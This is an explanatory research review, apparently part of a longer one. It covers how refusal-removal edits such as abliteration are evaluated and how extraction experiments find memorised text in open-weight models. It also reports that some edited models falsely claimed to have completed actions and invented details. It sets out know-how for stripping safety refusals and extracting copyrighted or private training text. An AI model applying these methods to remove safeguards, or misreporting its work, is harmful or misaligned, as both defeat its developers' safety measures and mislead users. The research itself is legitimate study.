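
Running full benchmarks is slow. Young estimates four to six hours of graphics-processor time for each 7-billion-parameter model, and a tool that tries 50 edits needs something faster. The usual choice is KL divergence. If $P$ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the edited model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

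where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Tokens that the original model considered likely count for more.

Developers measure it on harmless prompts because a successful edit should change only the responses to harmful ones. If the probabilities also change when someone asks for a recipe, the edit has had an unintended effect. Measuring only the first token of the reply takes little compute, because the model reads the prompt once and nobody has to generate or grade a reply. It also avoids comparing probabilities across different texts. Once two models have chosen different first words, they are continuing different texts, and their later probabilities are no longer directly comparable.

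Arditi and colleagues rejected any candidate direction whose removal caused an average divergence of 0.1 or more on 32 harmless prompts. The directions they chose scored between 0.014 and 0.092. Young treats values below 0.1 as excellent and values above 1.0 as a sign of substantial change. Heretic searches for ways to lower both the divergence and the number of refusals.

Across eight models edited with Heretic, Young found that those with higher divergence also tended to keep more refusals, with a correlation of 0.87, so a high divergence does not mean that a tool has removed refusals more thoroughly. Zephyr refused only 2 of 100 harmful requests after an edit with a divergence of 0.076, while Qwen2.5 7B still refused 42 after an edit with a divergence of 1.646. Some models are apparently harder to edit cleanly.

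### What KL divergence misses

A model can lose abilities even when its divergence is low. Heretic's edit of DeepSeek had the lowest divergence of the eight, at 0.043, but the model lost 4.47 points on GSM8K. Mistral lost almost nothing with a divergence of 0.317, while Yi lost 18.81 points with a divergence of 0.248. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but in the original study, Qwen 7B also lost 6.3 points on GSM8K even though its divergence of 0.069 stayed under the 0.1 limit.

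The choice of token explains part of this. A solution to a mathematics problem is many tokens long, so an edit could leave the first word unchanged but disrupt the arithmetic that follows. The divergence may also be high when the answers are equally good, for example if the edited model opens its replies with "Here" instead of "Sure".

Averaging also hides some changes. If an edit has no effect on 95 of 100 prompts but causes a large divergence of 1.0 on each of the other five, the average is 0.05 and the edit passes.

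Even on a single prompt, the number does not show whether the model's preferred answer has changed. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.55 and a second answer 0.45, and an edit swaps the two. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

$$0.55 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.02$$

Under greedy decoding, the edited model gives the second answer every time, yet the divergence is only a fifth of the usual limit. If the probabilities instead start at 0.95 and 0.05 and the edit moves them to 0.75 and 0.25, the preferred answer stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.14, which is over the limit. KL divergence measures how far probability has moved, and when two answers are nearly tied, a small movement is enough to reverse their order.

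Finally, the check covers only the prompts someone chose to include. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as rewriting a sentence in the negative. An edit could pass the check on requests like these and still change how a model answers questions about conspiracy theories.

### Lower scores on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. Every one of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited scored lower on it afterwards:

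| Model family | Change in TruthfulQA score, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B) | −4.6, −3.7, −2.5, −1.4 points |
| Yi (6B, 34B) | −5.9, −3.5 |
| Gemma (2B, 7B) | −5.4, −2.4 |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | −3.7, −1.4, −1.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | −3.4, −2.3 |

The average drop is 3.2 points. Most of the individual drops are small enough to be chance, but all 13 scores fell, which would happen only about once in 8,000 tries if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The true odds are less extreme because models from the same family are related. In all five families, larger models had smaller drops. The study was not designed to test the effect of size, and five families are not enough to explain it.

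Later evidence is broadly consistent but less clear. Kabir and Tiganj report that fine-tuning on harmful answers caused the widest decline on tests of truthfulness, bias and ethics. The effect of abliteration generally fell between those of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its size differed between Qwen and Llama. Nanfack and colleagues tested a method that transforms activations instead of deleting a direction. They describe its TruthfulQA scores as comparable to the unedited model's, which could still mean a drop of a point or two.

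Arditi and colleagues suggest that the drop is related to refusal. TruthfulQA has categories for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, where safety training affects how a model responds. One question is why the government lies about the truth that UFOs are alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B answered that there is no conclusive evidence for this and that many sightings have ordinary explanations. The edited version called it "the eternal question" and listed reasons why governments might hide the truth, though it first noted that there is no definitive proof. Disputing a question's premise is a mild way of declining to answer it as asked, so it makes sense that an edit aimed at refusal would also make a model less likely to do this.

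The habit does not disappear completely. When the researchers asked the edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there is none and began to list evidence that the Earth is round.

Arditi and colleagues cite a similar drop in TruthfulQA scores in work by Yang and colleagues, who removed refusals by fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning and abliteration change the weights in very different ways, which suggests that the loss of refusal itself causes the drop. The evidence is not conclusive, because fine-tuning on harmful answers could lower truthfulness in some other way.

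### Does the model lose knowledge or answer differently?

A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that the edit damaged the model's knowledge, or that the model still has the knowledge but has become more likely to go along with a false idea. In the version Arditi and colleagues used, the benchmark supplies true and false answers, and the score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true ones. A drop of three points means that this share fell by 0.03 on average, which either change could cause.

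The other benchmarks suggest that the edit changed the models' willingness rather than their knowledge. MMLU also tests factual knowledge, and the average score on it fell by only half a point in the same 13 models. An edit that erased facts at random should have lowered both scores by similar amounts. The edit may still have damaged something more specific, such as the model's internal distinction between true and false statements. If that distinction lies partly along the refusal direction, removing the direction would weaken it.

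A direct test would use a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. A researcher could train probes to separate true statements from false ones before and after the edit, and record the model's answers to related questions each time. A drop in the probe's accuracy would mean the edit had damaged the information. If the probe stayed accurate while the answers got worse, the information would still be there, but the model would be using it differently. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, however, and the model may never have relied on it when choosing an answer.

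Kabir and Tiganj ran a similar test of the models' knowledge of harm, rather than of facts. They showed each edited model a harmful request and asked it to rate how far the request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. The abliterated Llama gave nearly the same ratings as the original. So did both models trained by reinforcement learning, even though they carried out the same requests when asked. Abliteration made Qwen's ratings noticeably less accurate, and fine-tuning made the ratings collapse in both model families.

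The Llama result fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The Qwen result shows that an edit can affect both. This may be because Kabir and Tiganj, like Arditi and colleagues, calculated their direction from harmful and harmless requests. Such a direction may include part of the model's representation of harm as well as its tendency to refuse.

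Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety standards before replying to harmful requests, and had another language model score the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The abliterated Qwen became moderately less harmful, and the abliterated Llama, which had kept its ability to recognise harm, improved more. The scores for the models trained by reinforcement learning fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 in Llama. They conclude that a model responds to this instruction if it can still recognise harm, and describe the fine-tuned models as barely responsive. That description fits the fine-tuned Qwen, whose score fell from 4.8 to 4.1, but not the fine-tuned Llama, whose score fell from 4.9 to 2.5. The fine-tuned Llama improved about as much as the Llama trained by reinforcement learning, although it had largely lost the ability to rate requests correctly. Recognising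 harm may help a model respond to such an instruction, but something else must matter too.

### Changes in tone and behaviour

Abliterated models often still use cautious language, even when they answer harmful requests. Young checked 900 replies to such requests. A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "illegal" counted 72.2% of them as answers, while a classifier trained to recognise refusals counted 95.7%. The two methods disagreed mostly on replies that answered the request but included a warning or disclaimer. In an extreme example from Arditi and colleagues, the edited Qwen 72B first said that it could not help with an illegal activity and then outlined how to do it.

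They also ran preliminary experiments on how the edited models generally behave in conversation, and found no sign of a personality change outside refusal. Kabir and Tiganj tested this more systematically by giving their models personality questionnaires written for people. Fine-tuning on harmful answers changed the responses most. Abliteration had a more moderate effect, and on questionnaires modelled on the "Big Five" personality test, the abliterated Llama stayed close to the original. A model's answers to questions about itself may not match how it behaves in other tasks, such as the decision task in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*.

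The way the refusal direction is removed also affects ordinary replies. Arditi and colleagues compared their method, which removes each activation's component in that direction, with a cruder one that subtracts the full difference vector $d$ from every activation at one layer. Both stop refusals about equally well. But activations from harmless requests don't extend far in the refusal direction, so removing that component changes them little, whereas subtracting a fixed vector pushes them well outside their normal range. To measure the effect, the researchers had each altered model read the original's replies to harmless requests and recorded the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens and rises as the model gives those tokens less probability. In Yi 34B, the loss was 0.191 originally, 0.259 after removal and 0.680 after subtraction. Even removal made the model somewhat less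 likely to produce its original replies. Shifts of this size can matter when researchers measure memorisation, because they multiply many token probabilities together.

Training away refusals can have wider effects on behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which was trained to help with requests but not trained for safety. Before any further training, the model scored 7% on a measure of misaligned answers, and the problems were confined to a few narrow areas. The researchers think the helpful-only training caused them. When they fine-tuned the model on harmless data written by people, or on artificial examples of cheating at tasks, the score rose to as much as three times its original level. They had not established whether other models would react the same way.

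Abliteration may not carry the same risk, because it gives the model no examples of behaviour to generalise from. It could still weaken related habits, such as admitting that a task is impossible. Kabir and Tiganj found that their models trained by reinforcement learning claimed to have completed actions they could not perform, and invented details about things that do not exist. A short round of further training greatly reduced these false claims without bringing back safety refusals. Abliteration seems to preserve at least some of a model's ability to admit its limits, since the models that Joad and colleagues tested without the safety direction still declined many impossible requests.

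## How do full output probabilities reveal memorised text?

A model that has memorised a passage gives an unusually high probability to each of its tokens in turn. Anyone who has the weights can check for this without having the model generate any text. They feed the passage to the model, read the probability of each token that comes next in the passage, and multiply those probabilities. The product is the chance that the model would write out the passage word for word.

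A model has memorised specific training text when that text has left a strong enough imprint on its weights that the model may be able to reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, call "memorisation" an unfortunate choice of word because it suggests a person studying for an exam. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised text, and it is the usual evidence of memorisation.

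### The yes-or-no test

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split passages from the training data into a prefix and a continuation. They gave the model the prefix and counted the passage as extractable if greedy decoding reproduced the continuation exactly. For example, suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and its greedy output is "555-6789", the number is extractable. In their experiments the continuation was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

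This test can miss text that the model often reproduces. Suppose 49 of the 50 true tokens each have a probability of 0.99, and the remaining one has a probability of 0.45 while another token has 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the other token, so the model fails the test. But the probability of the whole continuation is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.45, or about 0.275, so a user who samples from the model would get the exact text in more than a quarter of attempts on average.

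*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of memorised text that greedy decoding misses in Pythia 12B, an open-weight model whose training data is public. In a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Olympics, greedy decoding gives the year as 1984, but sampling produces the true text 9.09% of the time. In another passage, the true token is the model's second most likely token at one position and its most likely token at all the others. Sampling reproduces that passage 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

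Greedy decoding can also make extraction look easier than it is. If each of the 50 true tokens in a passage has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding reproduces the passage perfectly, but sampling would reproduce it only about eight times in a trillion attempts.

The greedy decoding test can even rank two models in the wrong order. Hayes and colleagues compared Pythia 1B with GPT-Neo 1.3B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in both models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted more emails from Pythia, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo, however many attempts the researchers allowed.

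### Reading the probability of a whole passage

Teacher forcing means feeding the model a fixed text and reading the probability it gives to each actual next token. It works because a transformer computes an output vector at every position of its input. For a 100-token passage, the vector at position 50 scores every candidate for token 51, the vector at position 51 scores every candidate for token 52, and so on. The researcher knows the true tokens and looks up their probabilities. Even if the model gives a higher probability to a different token at some position, the next prediction is still based on the true text.

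For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $j$ tokens, the sequence probability is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The prefix tokens do not count towards the product. They only give the model its context. Here is the calculation for an invented continuation of four tokens:

| True token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | −0.105 |
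| Second | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Fourth | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| Whole continuation | 0.342 (product) | −1.073 (sum) |

Software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities and converts the sum back at the end, because multiplying many probabilities can give a number too small to store. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a combined probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is below the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent.

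A single pass through the model supports many measurements. Hayes and colleagues point out that a researcher who keeps the log probability of every token can later move the boundary between prefix and continuation and add up a different set of these values. A researcher who keeps the full output vectors can also calculate $p_z$ for other decoding settings.

The method works only on text the researcher already has. Teacher forcing can show whether a model has memorised a particular page of a novel, but it cannot find a memorised phone number that the researcher does not already know.

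### How many samples would it take?

Hayes and colleagues used $p_z$ to define extraction over repeated attempts. They call a passage "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if $n$ independent samples from the same prefix have a probability of at least $p$ of producing the exact continuation at least once.

The formula follows in a few steps. One sample fails to match with probability $1 - p_z$, so all $n$ samples fail with probability $(1 - p_z)^n$. The chance of at least one match is therefore $1 - (1 - p_z)^n$. Setting this equal to $p$ and solving for $n$ gives

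$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-p_z)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, then $p_z$ is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. For a 95% chance of at least one match, $n$ is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99485), which comes to 580 samples. The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Probability of each token | $p_z$ for 50 tokens | Average samples until a match | Samples for a 95% chance |
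|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 70,000 | about 210,000 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Small differences in each token's probability have a very large effect over 50 tokens. To test the formula, Hayes and colleagues used Pythia 6.9B to generate 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The share of passages that the model reproduced matched the prediction.

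The definition does not fix $n$ and $p$, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A stock phrase that appears once in ten samples is harmless, but a credit card number that appears once in a thousand may not be, especially if a thief can check which numbers are real. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a 50-token continuation as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.001. They chose this threshold as scientific evidence of memorisation and suggest that copyright law might need a different one, since text that takes thousands of prompts to reproduce may pose little practical risk.

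Under this definition, the greedy test overstates the risk from a user who tries a few times and greatly understates the risk from one who keeps trying. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B. If a passage counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, sampling needs more than 17 attempts per email to reach the same rate. With unlimited attempts, sampling extracts 9.04%.

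### Telling memorised text from predictable text

A passage can have a high $p_z$ even if the model has not memorised it. For example, any competent model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" for another 50 tokens. The ideal control would be to train the same model many times, sometimes with the passage and sometimes without it, and compare the probabilities. Hayes and colleagues note that such methods require training on the order of hundreds of models, which is impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore use several controls that need less compute.

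The simplest way to distinguish memorisation from chance is to use a long continuation. Perplexity is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability per token. Unedited Qwen2.5 7B has a perplexity of 7.55 on general text, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.13 per token. At that rate, a particular 5-token continuation has a probability of about 1 in 25,000, and a particular 50-token continuation about 1 in 10⁴⁴. These figures are based on an average, and formulaic text is much easier to predict.

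Another control is text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. They tested about 62,000 passages from one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the highest $p_z$ was around 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below their threshold of 0.001. Four books are a small sample, but with a gap that wide it is hard to see how ordinary predictability could explain values above the threshold.

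Hayes and colleagues ran a similar check with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that was not in Pythia's training data. Even with 500,000 samples per email, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. This comparison is weaker than the one with new books, because spam and office email are different kinds of writing.

Researchers can also hold the text constant and change the model. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of models that had learned from an 825-gigabyte public dataset called The Pile, on passages from that dataset. They then gave the same passages to GPT-2 models of similar size, which had learned from a different dataset. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed about 40% of the passages and GPT-2 about 6%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Its score also did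 not rise with model size, whereas GPT-Neo's did, so better general prediction cannot explain why the larger GPT-Neo models completed more. (Both percentages are far higher than they would be for typical training text, because the researchers deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in The Pile.)

A comparison model may have been trained on the same words from another source. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model scored above the threshold in four small areas of the book, all containing famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 had very probably memorised these from other sources. A high $p_z$ is therefore evidence that a model has memorised certain words, but does not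 identify the document they came from.

A longer prefix makes memorised text easier to extract. In Carlini's test set, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Cooper and colleagues extended the prefix to 800 tokens, and unseen text from the 2025 books still stayed far below the threshold. This suggests that extra context alone does not make text predictable enough to cross it.

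Repetition within a passage is harder to rule out. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models on strings of random letters, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. Early in training, most of the models learned which letters occurred and guessed among them, which with a two-letter alphabet is right half the time without any memorisation. They learned which letter came at each position only later. But when a long string consisted of a short random string repeated several times, the models could predict the repeats from the context. A song's chorus could similarly have a high $p_z$ because the prefix already contains it. Comparison models help detect this, since they would score highly on the chorus too.

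Speicher and colleagues also found that models memorise the tokens of a string in no particular order, so a measure that requires an unbroken run, such as $p_z$, can miss partly memorised text. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.0001, $p_z$ is about 0.00006, well below Cooper's threshold, even though the model predicts nearly the whole passage. Cooper and colleagues accept this kind of error and describe their results as a lower bound.

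### How temperature and top-k sampling change the result

Like a refusal rate, $p_z$ depends on the decoding method as well as the weights. The same output vectors give different values of $p_z$ at different temperatures, and adjusting the temperature can change it in an unexpected direction.

In the earlier passage, 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.45. We assume here that each true token has only one rival. Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

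| Temperature | Each of the 49 easy tokens | The difficult token | $p_z$ | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.475 | 0.004 | 687 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the 49 easy tokens nearly certain, which raises $p_z$ even though the difficult token becomes less likely. At 0.1, the model usually picks the rival token, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding and $p_z$ falls to zero. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the difficult token slightly more likely, but each of the other 49 becomes slightly less likely, and together these small losses lower $p_z$.

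Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position and rescales their probabilities. Much of this research uses a temperature of 1 and a $k$ of 40. A true token that stays in the list becomes slightly more likely. In the three-token toy model from the beginning, a $k$ of 2 would drop "The" and raise "Sorry" from 0.245 to 0.269. But if any true token in the continuation falls outside the list, $p_z$ is zero, and no number of samples will produce the passage. With a $k$ of 40, this happened to about 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron emails in Pythia 2.8B, which is why the extraction rate levelled off at 9.04%. Sampling from the full vocabulary gives every passage a nonzero probability.

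Hayes and colleagues found that a small $k$ extracts more memorised text when the user takes a single sample, while a larger $k$ extracts more over many samples. With a small $k$, the model mostly produces passages to which it assigns high probability. A larger $k$ also allows passages in which a true token ranks lower. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only under the same settings, and an extraction rate measured under one set of settings may not match what users experience under another.

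### What hosted services return

According to *Create chat completion*, an API reference page that lists models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's API can optionally return the log-probability of each token in a reply and up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. Support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

Developers who tested this got inconsistent results. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one of them quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did return log-probabilities for the tokens they chose. Requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though a later request for 20 succeeded on GPT-5.4. The behaviour evidently changed during the tests, and the results are not a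 statement of OpenAI's policy. According to a user in an earlier thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has not provided log-probabilities for any reasoning model since o1-preview.

Google's Gemini models have an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that this interface rejected a request for log-probabilities and was told that it did not support them yet. The reply does not cover Google's own request format.

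Even when OpenAI's log-probabilities are available, they cover only the tokens that the model writes, so a researcher cannot use teacher forcing to score a supplied passage in one pass. The researcher could instead send the prefix, request one token with its 20 alternatives, look for the true token in the list, add it to the prompt and repeat. A 50-token continuation would take 50 requests and 3,725 tokens of input. If the true token is not among the alternatives, its probability remains unknown. Twenty alternatives are also too few to reproduce the usual top-40 calculation. A chat service also treats the prompt as a message to answer, so the model may comment on the passage instead of continuing it.

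Providers have a commercial reason to withhold full output vectors, because the vectors contain information about the model's design. If $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $h$ is the final state of the residual stream, then

$$\text{scores} = W h$$

If $h$ has $d$ numbers, all possible score vectors lie in a space of only $d$ dimensions, even when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a vocabulary of three tokens whose scores are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2$. The third score is always the sum of the first two, and anyone can discover this by collecting enough output vectors. The same analysis of a real model reveals the width of its residual stream, which providers often keep secret. It also reveals the unembedding matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

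Returning only a short list of alternative tokens leaks less, but other API features can let users recover more. OpenAI's API lets users add a chosen amount to any token's score before sampling. If the returned log-probabilities included that addition, a user could push any token into the top 20, read its probability and subtract the effect. It is uncertain whether such leaks explain OpenAI's restriction on reasoning models, since the error message doesn't include a reason. One user in the earlier thread guessed that OpenAI was already altering the log-probabilities to hide information and then dropped the feature.

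### Using repeated samples instead

A researcher without access to probabilities can estimate $p_z$ by sampling many replies to the prefix and calculating the fraction that exactly match the true continuation. OpenAI's interface allows up to 128 replies per request and charges for all the tokens in them.

Sampling works well for strongly memorised text. For the passage with a $p_z$ of 0.275, 10 samples give a 95% chance of a match. At Cooper's threshold of 0.001, the same chance takes about 3,000 samples, or 150,000 tokens of output. Estimating $p_z$ at that threshold with a standard error of 10% would take about 100,000 samples, or 5 million tokens, whereas teacher forcing gives the exact value in one pass over 100 tokens.

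Failing to find a match is weak evidence that a passage isn't memorised. If $p_z$ is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will include no match. The amount of sampling needed also grows quickly for longer works. Cooper's procedure divides *The Great Gatsby* into about 27,000 overlapping passages, and taking 3,000 samples of each would produce about 4 billion tokens.

Sampling one token at a time uses fewer output tokens than sampling whole continuations. At each of the 50 positions in the true continuation, the researcher sends the prefix and the true text up to that point, samples the next token 100 times and records the fraction that are correct. The product of the 50 fractions is the estimated probability of the whole continuation. If every true token has a probability of 0.9, the standard error of this estimate is about 24% of its value, and the method uses 5,000 output tokens.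 Sampling whole continuations would take about 174,000 tokens to be equally precise. The method fails when a true token is so unlikely that it never appears in the 100 samples, because the estimate for the whole passage is then zero. It also requires the service to continue a text from the middle, which many chat services do not do reliably. If a reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before each reply, the method uses more output tokens, since OpenAI counts that reasoning as output.

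One advantage of sampling is that it can catch near-copies. $p_z$ covers only the exact text, so it excludes a continuation that differs by a single comma. Calculating the total probability of all near-copies is rarely feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 1.6 million ways to replace one token in a 50-token continuation and about 1.25 trillion ways to replace two. Hayes and colleagues give 39.2 million for the second figure, which leaves out a factor of 32,000. With samples, a researcher can count the replies that are close enough to the original.

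Near-copies matter because copyright infringement does not require an identical copy, as Lemley and Cooper explain. Cooper and colleagues report that in later work they could often get a nearly exact copy in a single attempt from passages with a $p_z$ of only about 0.001. Exact matching can therefore make a passage look a thousand times harder to extract than it is. When sampling from a hosted chat model, a refusal or an output filter can prevent a match even if the model has memorised the text.

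## What have memorisation experiments on open-weight models found?

Open-weight models have memorised very little of most books researchers have tested, but nearly all of a few. The main evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues, who measured $p_z$ across 200 books on 14 models. They took the books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated titles that the developers of the Llama and Pythia models used as training data. They sampled half of the 200 at random and picked the other half themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

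They tested a 100-token passage starting every ten characters, with the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the other 50 as the continuation. They calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie inside at least one continuation with a $p_z$ of 0.001 or more.

### Harry Potter and the other 199 books

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is 96.3%. The next table uses stricter thresholds and adds *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

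| Model | *Harry Potter*, $p_z$ at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on both books, so a model can train on a book without memorising it. Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, were barely memorised. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model in the study, most had a coverage below 2%.

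Models of similar size also differ widely on the same book. *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half, has coverage of 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both parts contain famous quotations, which the models, like Phi 4, may have learned from other sources.

Averages hide this unevenness. When Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from across Books3, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of them. If all 200,000 books were the same length, the model could have memorised a few sentences from every book, or the full text of 1,200 books and nothing from the rest. A copyright case usually concerns one particular book, and the average is almost no help in working out how much of that book the model has memorised.

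Low coverage can also result from a short prefix. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* is about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800. Long prefixes did not lift the unseen books from 2025 above the threshold, so with *Beloved* they must be bringing out text the model had already memorised.

In all these tests, the researcher supplies the true text before each continuation. To find out whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce a whole book without that help, Cooper and colleagues gave it only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several continuations at once (here, eight) and outputs the most probable one. Ordinary sampling would soon have departed from the book's text, because even with a 95% chance of getting each block of 50 tokens right, the model would get through 1,000 tokens without an error only about 36% of the time.

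The model wrote 50 tokens at a time with at most the last 3,000 as context, so it was soon continuing only its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling. The researchers had to help in one way, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. Their program replaced its end marker with the next chapter heading.

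Lemley and Cooper report that the same code, given the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, produced hundreds of pages of the novel almost word for word. Given the opening sentences of *Sandman Slim*, Llama wrote a different story, but it called the narrator James Stark, which is the name of the book's hero and was not in the prompt. Llama had evidently learned something about the novel without memorising the text.

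### Why models memorise some texts and not others

One explanation for the *Harry Potter* result is that the book is popular, so the web contains many copies of it and quotations from it. But outsiders cannot test this directly because they do not know how often each text occurred in Llama's training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training their own models and deciding at random how often a given passage would appear in each one's training data.

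The eight core Hubble models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose training data also contained book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers inserted each of these texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and removed any other copies they found. Because they assigned the number of copies at random, any consistent difference between passages with 0 copies and passages with 16 must come from the repetition.

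As expected, models memorised the inserted texts better when they trained on more copies of them. For the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised them less well than those trained on 100 billion. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones and needed fewer copies to do it.

The timing of the copies also strongly affected memorisation. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of the training. By the end of training, the models had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter. They memorised more when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

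When passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books appeared equally often in the training data, the 1-billion-parameter Hubble model memorised both about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed only minor differences. This supports the idea that models memorise famous books because their training data repeats them, although both Hubble models are far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B.

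Cooper found that Llama 3 models generally memorised more of each book than Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size, even though they were trained on more tokens (about 15 trillion). This seems to conflict with Hubble's finding on corpus size, but Hubble held the number of copies constant while varying the corpus, and Meta may not have. The newer training data may have contained more copies of the same books, or Meta may have trained on them more often or later in training. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

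The Hubble biographies show how memorisation could expose private information. Some were artificial, with details such as a name, a birthday and an identification number, and others came from real cases at the European Court of Human Rights. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt supplied enough of the rest. Memorising test questions did not make the models better at the task. On WinoGrande, a test in which a small change to a sentence reverses the correct answer, the models did worse on altered versions of questions they had memorised than on new questions.

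### Recovering post-training data

If models memorise their most recent training data best, the examples used in post-training should be among the easiest to extract. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using models whose developers had published those examples. They use "alignment data" to mean any data chosen to improve particular abilities, including mathematics and reasoning as well as safety.

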